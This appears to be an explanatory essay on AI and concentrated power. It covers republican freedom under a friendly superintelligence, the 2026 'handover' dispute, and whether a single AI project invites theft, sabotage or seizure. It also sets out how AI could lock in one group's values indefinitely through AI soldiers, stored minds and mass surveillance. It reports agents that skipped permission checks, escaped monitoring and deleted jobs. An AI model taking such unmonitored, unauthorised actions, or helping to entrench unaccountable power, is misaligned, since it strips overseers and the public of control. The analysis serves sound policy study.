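Suppose a small group gains decisive power through advanced AI, and its members are kind and competent and stay that way. They cure diseases, end poverty and mostly leave people alone. Arguments about cruel or corrupt rulers would not apply. Some philosophers think this would still be a disaster, because nobody could stop the group if it changed its mind. Others think people would have little to complain about.

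### The slave of a kind master

A slave may have a master so kind that he never gives an order. The slave chooses his own work, home and friends, but the master could take all of this away tomorrow, for any reason or none. Pettit, following a tradition dating back to the Roman republic, holds that the slave is unfree even though nobody interferes with him.

By Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in his sense, even if its holder has good intentions, when nothing forces the holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see those interests. A democratic government interferes with people constantly, for example by taxing them, but it doesn't dominate them if they can effectively challenge its decisions.

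Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* described a different idea of freedom, which he called negative liberty. In this sense, people are free to the extent that nobody prevents them from doing what they want. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a good deal of this freedom.

| Situation | Freedom as non-interference | Freedom as non-domination |
|---|---|---|
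| A slave whose master never interferes | Free | Unfree |
| A citizen who pays a tax that voters can repeal | Slightly less free | Free |
| People whom an AI power could overrule but leaves alone | Free | Unfree |

Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, say that their account can explain what is wrong with most slavery. They measure freedom partly by how likely interference is, and most masters are very likely to interfere. But the loss of freedom shrinks as that likelihood approaches zero, so the two accounts disagree most when the master is reliably kind. If a ruler's kindness might not last, people have reason to worry on both accounts.

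### Could people be free under a power they can't resist?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's account to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replied that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

Sparrow considered several ways in which a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only when this was good for them, but a benevolent dictator does the same and is still a dictator. It might ask people what they wanted and listen to their reasons. He thought this would not be enough, because citizens also need some way to stop a government that fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

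The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to want to harm anyone. He admitted that this case pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits, but he still thought people would be unfree unless the AI was unable to act against them. This difficulty doesn't arise when a company or government commands an obedient AI, because nobody can design human leaders to be incapable of wanting to harm people. Pettit's account therefore applies more clearly to people who control a superintelligence than to the superintelligence itself.

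Domination can also affect people before the ruler does anything. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Under a power that could ruin anyone, a newspaper might drop a critical story without being told to. Sparrow adds that people would find it harder to plan if they had to worry about how their superiors would respond.

Critics such as the philosopher Thomas Simpson object that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense, because enough other people could always join forces and overpower anyone. Pettit's defenders can answer that people who could join forces but haven't are not yet a single agent. Those people would first have to persuade one another, and some would refuse. A group with an obedient AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone outside the group.

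### The argument from consent

A separate argument concerns how the group obtained its power. It starts from the premise that no adult has natural authority over another, so nobody may acquire the power to overrule people without their authorisation. A group that gained this power by winning a race to superintelligence would not have asked for that authorisation, so it would have wronged people before making any decisions. Similarly, someone who secretly copied the keys to every house in a town would wrong the residents even if he never went inside.

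In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) similarly accuses today's AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

Consent is a difficult standard to apply because hardly anyone has consented to their own government. In the eighteenth century David Hume compared citizens to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board does not show that he agreed to the voyage. Many political theorists therefore require something weaker than actual consent, such as a fair procedure in which everyone has a say and can later try to change the result. A company that gained power by winning an AI race would not meet this weaker standard either.

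### Would a coalition or a popular vote solve the problem?

MacAskill favoured a coalition of democracies partly because its members could restrain one another. That would make it harder for any one leader to dominate the rest, but it would not protect people outside the coalition. The United States, Canada, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, or 13% of the world's population. If their coalition could overrule everyone, the other 87% would live under a power they had not chosen and could not vote out. A coalition of nearly all governments would include more people, but many of those governments are autocracies, which could join without their people's consent.

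A world referendum would address this more directly. But even if people representing 70% of the world's 8.2 billion approved, about 2.5 billion would get a ruler they had rejected. Ordinary elections also overrule minorities, but the losers can win next time. If voters created a power that nobody could remove, the losers would have no later chance to win, and people born afterward would never have had a vote.

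Unanimous consent would answer the objection about legitimacy for the people who gave it. It would not make them free in Pettit's sense, since someone who volunteers for slavery is still a slave. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give up their freedom.

A mandate that people could withdraw would be better on both counts. The Roman republic appointed dictators for at most six months, and the limit held for centuries, until Sulla and Caesar commanded armies more loyal to them than to the state. A time limit on an AI power would likewise need someone with the means to enforce it, perhaps by shutting down its data centres. But a group that others could shut down could no longer overrule everyone. Coalitions and votes can therefore prevent domination only if they limit the power itself, rather than just approve it.

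### Morgan Luck's defence of friendly domination

The philosopher Morgan Luck thinks being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) compares AI to a flight to explain why the best case matters. People board planes despite a small risk of a fatal crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board without asking about the odds. Likewise, if Sparrow is right that even friendly superintelligence would be bad, nobody needs to calculate the odds of making it friendly, unless the alternatives are worse.

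Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. People couldn't overthrow God or be God's equals, so God would dominate them for all the reasons Sparrow gives. Anyone who accepts those reasons should apparently want God not to exist. Luck expects many people, including some who don't believe in God, to reject that conclusion. He suggests they give up the premise that people should want to be completely free.

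Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and humanity decides to protect its luxury by attacking alien civilisations. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can intervene, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, as much as they can have while leaving room for someone to overrule them for the right reasons.

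Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the intimacy and care they need. He uses the example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, and does not claim that adults are like children.

Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for instance, wrote that he hoped there was no God. In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't.

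Pettit could also accept a law against attacking aliens, as long as people could contest how the authorities used it. Luck's best answer would be that all of humanity is corrupt in his story, so any human check would fail. But an AI that nobody could overrule would also leave the aliens defenceless if it misjudged them. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and courts can remove them from abusive homes.

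Luck's defence depends on a dominator with extremely good moral judgement, and he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would have such judgement. His argument gives much less support to rule by a kind chief executive with an obedient superintelligence. The AI might give excellent advice, but the executive would decide when to overrule everyone else. If Luck is right, people should prefer an AI that could refuse its owner's orders, but that ability would give the AI some of the independence that Barak considers undemocratic.

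### Is political standing worth more than welfare?

About 60 million people die each year, including nearly five million children under five. If a benevolent AI power could prevent most of these deaths, its beneficiaries might not care much that they couldn't vote it out. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that he would like to be the family pet and have someone take care of him all the time. On the view that only welfare ultimately matters, people value political standing because rulers whom nobody can remove usually treat people badly, and standing has no further value once the ruler is certain to treat people well.

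This argument is strongest if the alternative is the world as it is now. If an AI discovered a cure for malaria, the cure would save just as many lives if the AI's owners had no power over the patients, and the same is true of most other inventions. Unchecked power would do more to improve welfare if the power itself prevented a disaster, for example by stopping a nuclear war or another group's attempt to build a dangerous AI. Even Sparrow allows that people might have to agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he thinks they should regard this as a threat and not a promise.

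People may also value running their own lives for its own sake. Most parents let their adult children make bad decisions about careers and marriages, even when they are fairly sure they know better. Someone who thinks these parents are right to do so has a reason to object to rule by a benevolent AI power, even if it would make people healthier and happier.

Luck notes that Pettit treats non-domination as a matter of degree, varying in intensity and extent. An AI power that could easily interfere in almost any choice by anyone, without fear of punishment, would make domination nearly as intense and extensive as possible. A follower of Pettit could reasonably call that a catastrophe. Someone who gives political standing less weight could agree that it was wrong and still accept it if it saved enough lives.

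### The public dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026 people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about "handover", the proposal that humanity should let AI decide the direction of its future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought handover was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus.

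After moving to San Francisco, the writer Ruxandra Teslo heard a similar view from a person who builds AI at a large company. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option after superintelligence. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it. She also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this.

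In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. She linked this view to Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. Mills noted that he also expected that people would often want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

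Other AI leaders disagreed, at least in public. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposed letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report.

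Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and said that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. The remarks Mills quoted are weak evidence that Amodei wants AI to rule. Most of them concern particular tasks. The imagined economy comes closer to government by AI, but Amodei presented it as only one possibility.

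The distinction between governing and doing a task doesn't always separate safe uses of AI from dangerous ones. Patients who take an AI-designed drug keep their political power and can stop taking it. Fighting a war is also a task, but an army of AI systems could make its commander impossible to resist. Under Pettit's account, the test would be whether the people affected could take the task back.

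Promises of "human control" also don't specify which humans would have it. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence would also be a human in control. Everyone else would depend on that executive's goodwill, as the slave depends on his kind master's.

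Mowshowitz complains that opponents of handover have no workable alternative. He discusses Barak's proposal to keep people in charge by using AI to monitor and control other AI. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handover and is less likely to fail is not to build superintelligent AI. Sparrow argued similarly in 2023 that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, however friendly its makers expect it to be.

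## Is a single AI project a bigger target for theft, attack or takeover?

Even if the people who run an AI project are careful and well-meaning, someone else could take the AI from them or stop it from working. A thief could copy the model weights. A hostile state could sabotage the project. An insider, a new owner or a head of government could take control of it.

Theft, sabotage and takeover have different results. A thief gets the model while the owner keeps it, so one more actor has advanced AI. Sabotage may leave nobody with a working system for a while. A takeover removes the previous leaders and gives the usurper the model. Merging several projects into one could therefore reduce one of these dangers while increasing another.

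### Would one project be easier to protect?

In their Forethought note on merging the Western AGI projects, Hadshar and Davidson give two reasons why a single project might be more secure. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more to spend on security than any of several smaller projects, and its ties to the US government would give it access to the state's best protection.

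But attackers would probably respond to the merger. China might see a single national project as a greater threat and put more effort into stealing from it. It might also start earlier, before the project had finished building its defences. A merged project could also employ more people than the separate companies did. Suppose three companies with 100 employees each merge, and a government eager to beat China expands the staff to 1,000. The new project would have one set of defences instead of three, but it would have more than three times as many people for spies to bribe, threaten or deceive than the three companies had combined.

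Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would have stronger motives to try, and they couldn't tell which effect was larger. They thought merging projects was more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, fits this pattern. It was a single government project under wartime secrecy, with around 130,000 workers at its peak. Germany seems to have learned almost nothing useful about it, but the Soviet Union had several agents inside, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design. The Soviets still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

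A government could also protect several companies without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the United States could provide strong security or require it by law, and that research could make it cheaper. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop better security for AI hardware, software and staff. If the government paid for this research once, every company could use the results.

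Critics of Hadshar and Davidson doubt that several projects could ever be as secure as one. A thief needs to steal from only one project, so in the critics' view the projects together are only as secure as the weakest of them. More projects also mean more people who could leak secrets or turn out to be spies.

The weakest-link argument is strongest when the projects are equally advanced. If the least secure project is also behind, thieves get a weaker model, which might still help someone build a weapon but wouldn't let them overtake the leader. The best companies were nearly level in December 2026, so a thief could have stolen from the least secure of them without getting a much weaker model.

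### One chance of theft compared with five

Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of stealing a single project's weights. If there are five projects, each is a less tempting target, so suppose the chance falls to 15% for each. Attackers then have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.85^5) of stealing from at least one project and about a one in 13,000 chance (0.15^5) of stealing from all five.

Those figures hold only if the thefts are independent. As with alignment failures, the projects may share some of the risk, in this case because they use the same chips, cloud providers and software. The last column shows the figures if half of each project's 15% risk is shared.

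| Thefts needed for catastrophe | One project | Five projects, independent thefts | Five projects, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 20% | 56% | 39% |
| At least three | – | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| Every project | 20% | 0.008% | 7.5% |

If any leak would be fatal, for example because the model could help terrorists start a pandemic, a single project is much safer. Five independent projects would match the single project's 20% risk of theft only if the chance of theft at each were about 4.4%. But if the danger is that someone gains all the leading AI at once, the single project is worse, even when the five projects share half their risk.

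Someone who copied a single project's model would not gain sole control of advanced AI, because the project would keep the original. The thief would become the project's only rival, and might prevent it from dominating the world. To gain sole control, the thief would also have to disable the project or take it over. The bottom row of the table therefore describes the danger of takeover better than the danger of theft.

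### How secure were AI companies in 2026?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), written for the research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a project's weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company that one of the paper's co-authors runs. The paper also defines five levels of security. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs. Level 5 could plausibly defeat "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions", according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt to specify what that level requires.

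Neither of the two leading companies is close to level 5. In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below (cited in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems.

However, Anthropic had already conceded the main point in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page document. Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic believes that no leading developer can currently stop those attackers. Its disagreement with the reviewers is therefore about how well it can keep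 out ordinary criminals.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

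The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which slows theft because model weights are very large files. If a model took up one terabyte and data could leave at only one megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly twelve days to copy it, and the company might notice in that time.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have become public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a spy agency that succeeded would keep quiet. Less serious breaches have become public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors used a software flaw to reach models they had no permission to use, including Mythos Preview,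 which was exposed for about two weeks. The contractors did not take any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The four models belong to different developers, so if the accusation is right, attackers do pursue several projects at once, as the last column of the table assumes.

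A single project that sold nothing to the public could largely avoid distillation (training a model on another model's answers), whereas competing companies have to let customers use their models. But blocking distillation makes other ways of copying a model more attractive. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as companies make distillation harder.

Spies could steal researchers' insights about how to train better models, as well as the model weights. RAND researchers point out in a follow-up report that these insights may be harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen. A merger would put every company's best ideas in one organisation, where a single well-placed spy might learn them all.

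Companies have started to treat their own staff as a risk. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence to watch for threats among its employees, and told investors it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. Most employees at Meta can't enter its superintelligence laboratory's building, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

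### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

A state that couldn't steal its rival's AI might try to destroy it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI. If the United States were close to building superintelligence, China and Russia would be better off stopping the project in time. The United States could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and the AI could threaten everyone if it didn't.

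Rival states could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If that failed, they could attack the power stations that supply the data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the great powers. A state that expects sabotage should be less willing to try for dominance.

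"Superintelligence Strategy" opposed a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because the data centres it needed would be too large to hide, and rivals would know exactly what to attack. To keep the situation stable, the paper recommended that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let one another inspect AI projects.

Chinese officials see American AI as a threat. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, cited Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. His remarks suggest a motive for sabotage, but they fall far short of a threat to bomb data centres.

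Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a state may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence. The leading companies already have models that outsiders haven't seen, and a better training method could produce a sudden advance without changing how a data centre looks from the air. A state might therefore wait too long for proof or start a war because of a wrong guess.

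Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon had more centrifuges than before the attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to expand a secret weapons programme. But a short delay could matter more in AI. If the leader is only three months ahead, sabotage that delays it by three months removes the whole lead.

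Having several projects makes sabotage less useful. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of disabling any project it attacks. Its chance of disabling all five of a country's projects would be only about 8% (0.6^5), assuming the attacks succeed or fail independently. A country with several projects is therefore less vulnerable, but also harder for its rivals to restrain. People who fear a dominant AI power might regard the vulnerability of a single project as a safeguard, but it is a dangerous one because it depends on great powers attacking each other's infrastructure.

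The number of projects matters little if the attack is on something they all need. Hadshar and Davidson note that centralising American AI might provoke China to blockade Taiwan. A blockade that cut off TSMC's chips would hurt several projects as much as a single one.

### Why one seizure would be enough

Someone who took over the only leading project would control its weights, data centres and staff, and nobody outside would have comparable AI to oppose them with. With five projects, someone who seized one would still face the other four.

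A group of insiders could take over a single AI project in a coup, but control can also change hands legally. In February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and its board refused. If OpenAI had been the only leading project and the board had accepted, the buyers would have gained control of the world's most advanced AI through an ordinary business deal. A government could try to block such a sale, but it might also be the buyer.

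Nationalisation has precedents in the United States. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 to move troops and supplies, and the government gave them back in 1920. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned the mills.

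Truman couldn't have used the steel mills he seized in 1952 to defy the Supreme Court. A president who seized the most advanced AI might be able to use it to replace officials who refused to go along, or to outmanoeuvre the legal challenge. If a ruling took two months and capability doubled every month, the seized project's AI could become about four times as capable before the court ruled. In a slow takeoff, a court could probably still reverse the seizure, as the Supreme Court did in 1952.

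A president with legal authority over every company could seize them all, but having several companies may still make this harder in practice. Each company could sue, and its engineers could move abroad or refuse to cooperate. Seizing several companies would also be conspicuous, which would give Congress and the public time to react.

A project that already belongs to the state offers no such warning, because every new head of government inherits it. If each one has a 5% chance of being willing to use it to seize power, the chance that at least one of five leaders is willing is about 23%. The founders could write strict rules for the project, but a later leader might be able to change them.

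Supporters of nationalisation can point out that American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945 and none has used them to become a dictator. But nuclear weapons are of little use for governing one's own country, whereas advanced AI could collect taxes and watch the opposition.

A government can be involved in AI development without owning it or combining it into a single project. Hadshar and Davidson mention defence contracts and public–private partnerships, which would let officials use and supervise AI while several companies continued to develop it. The companies would keep some independence, though a government that was their largest customer could still put a lot of pressure on them.

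AI systems working inside a project could also threaten it. Anthropic disclosed that an employee's AI agent had started other agents that skipped permission checks on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. None of Anthropic's automated monitors covered these agents, and the company learned about them only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record that could confirm it. A misaligned agent trying to take control would have avoided such visible damage.

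Better security against theft may make it easier for the project's own leaders to take over. When fewer people have access to the weights, fewer are in a position to notice a leader misusing them. Staff who watch for spies could also identify potential whistleblowers, and a closed building makes it harder for critics elsewhere in the company to learn what is going on. Some measures help against both dangers. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights, which could stop a thief or a chief executive acting alone, if the second person is free to refuse.

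## Could one group's values be made permanent?

Most tyrannies since the Second World War have ended within a few decades. Some researchers think that a group controlling advanced AI could keep its values in force for thousands or even millions of years, which would be the most extreme form of lock-in. They base this view on a list of what has brought down past regimes, asking whether AI could prevent each cause.

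### How past tyrannies ended

The worst of Stalin's and Mao's rule ended when they died. Political killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died in 1953, and Deng Xiaoping began to reverse Mao's economic policies within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. Both deaths also started succession struggles, in which Stalin's colleagues shot his security chief and Mao's arrested his widow. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after 12 years. In Romania in 1989, protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against them, and within days soldiers arrested and executed Nicolae Ceaușescu.

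The political scientist Milan Svolik found that betrayal is more common than any of these. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he examined how 303 dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths and exits that followed a set procedure, such as an election or hereditary succession.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
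| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A few dictators gain so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik notes that their rule usually ends in some other way. An invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

Coups have also become rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military coups accounted for almost half of dictators' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than a tenth in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War.

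*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its basic rules about who can lead and whose interests count. The regime survived the dictator's fall about half the time. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military regimes and one-man dictatorships was 8.

More than half of the autocratic regimes that collapsed were followed by another autocracy. Iran, for example, was an autocracy both before and after its 1979 revolution, but the clerics who took over had very different values from the Shah's. A country can therefore live under autocrats for a century without any one group's values lasting that long.

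### How low the risk of collapse would have to be

Suppose a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year. Its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t, and its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − p). Geddes and colleagues found that about 2% of monarchies and 13% of military regimes collapsed each year.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
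|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 years | Effectively zero |
| 2% | 34 years | 1 in 590 million |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | About 6,900 years | 90% |

To cut its annual risk of collapse from 2% to 0.01%, a regime would have to eliminate 99.5% of the risk, so removing one source would not be enough. If insiders caused 68% of the risk, as in Svolik's count of leaders, a regime that made betrayal by insiders impossible would still face a 0.64% chance of collapse each year. Its half-life would rise from 34 years to about 108.

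The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, but it might fall as rulers learned to control their opponents, or rise as officials stopped telling them the truth. Historical records also can't show that a risk as low as 0.01% is achievable. Being 95% confident of that would require observing about 30,000 years of rule without a collapse, and Geddes and colleagues' whole data set has 4,587 country-years. Anyone who expects a regime to last for millennia has to explain how it would avoid each cause of collapse.

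### How AI could remove the causes of collapse

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offered an explanation of how one group could lock in its values permanently. They assumed AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. They asked whether lock-in would be feasible under those conditions, and said much less about how likely lock-in is.

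The institution would first store its values in a form that stays usable. Written laws are poorly suited to this because nobody can ask a dead author how a rule applies to a new technology. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that has discussed the founders' wishes with them in great detail. The founders' values would then outlive them without being open to reinterpretation by heirs, because computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a piece of data independently had a 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of five copies would be wrong only about once in 100,000 checks.

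AI systems would next take over the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the ruler would no longer depend on people who might betray him. But these systems would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their goals. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, test them in simulated crises and have other AI systems supervise them. In a difficult case, it could start up the original stored mind and ask for a ruling. It could also start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they reached the same answer.

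Accidents and natural disasters would be a smaller problem. If the institution kept copies of its AI systems and the means to rebuild in many places, no earthquake or fire could destroy it. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could block sunlight for years, but the AI systems could keep running on nuclear power. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. If that were the only danger, the institution would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700,000 years.

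The institution would still have human opponents, but it could in principle assign an AI guard to every person. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so guarding eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 7% of 2022 output. Finnveden and his co-authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space.

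| What ended past regimes | What would prevent it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death or a disputed succession | A stored mind that can interpret his wishes | The stored mind understands them correctly |
| Betrayal by insiders | AI soldiers and officials | Alignment works |
| Change of belief | Resets and checks against the stored mind | The checks detect gradual changes |
| Revolt | AI surveillance and force | Both are cheap and reliable |
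| Foreign rivals | Worldwide dominance | No independent power remains |

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dictator could prevent revolt by choosing what his subjects want. Most future beings might be AI systems, and whoever designed them could choose their preferences. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator could then have subjects who sincerely supported him, and he would not need to spy on them. MacAskill also imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

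The ruler's death may matter less than these scenarios suggest. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. This fits Svolik's evidence, since most dictators who fall to insiders do so before old age can kill them. But the average includes rulers like Stalin and Mao, whose cases matter most for lock-in. They had already made themselves safe from their colleagues, and without ageing they might have ruled for much longer.

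### Bryan Caplan on world government

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about permanent tyranny in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), well before the current AI boom. He estimated that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argued that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest to try to remake human nature.

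Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. In a post about the chapter for the economics website Econlib (2005), he argued that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian party needs each new generation of leaders to believe in the system. If freer countries exist, the party has to let future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, but those who see how foreigners live may stop believing. Caplan thought this had happened to members of the Soviet Communist Party.

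A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and its future leaders would have no better-run country to compare with their own. Caplan concluded that the main political danger was movement towards world government, and the main technological danger was anything that made succession easier. The stored minds described in *AGI and Lock-in* would make succession easier.

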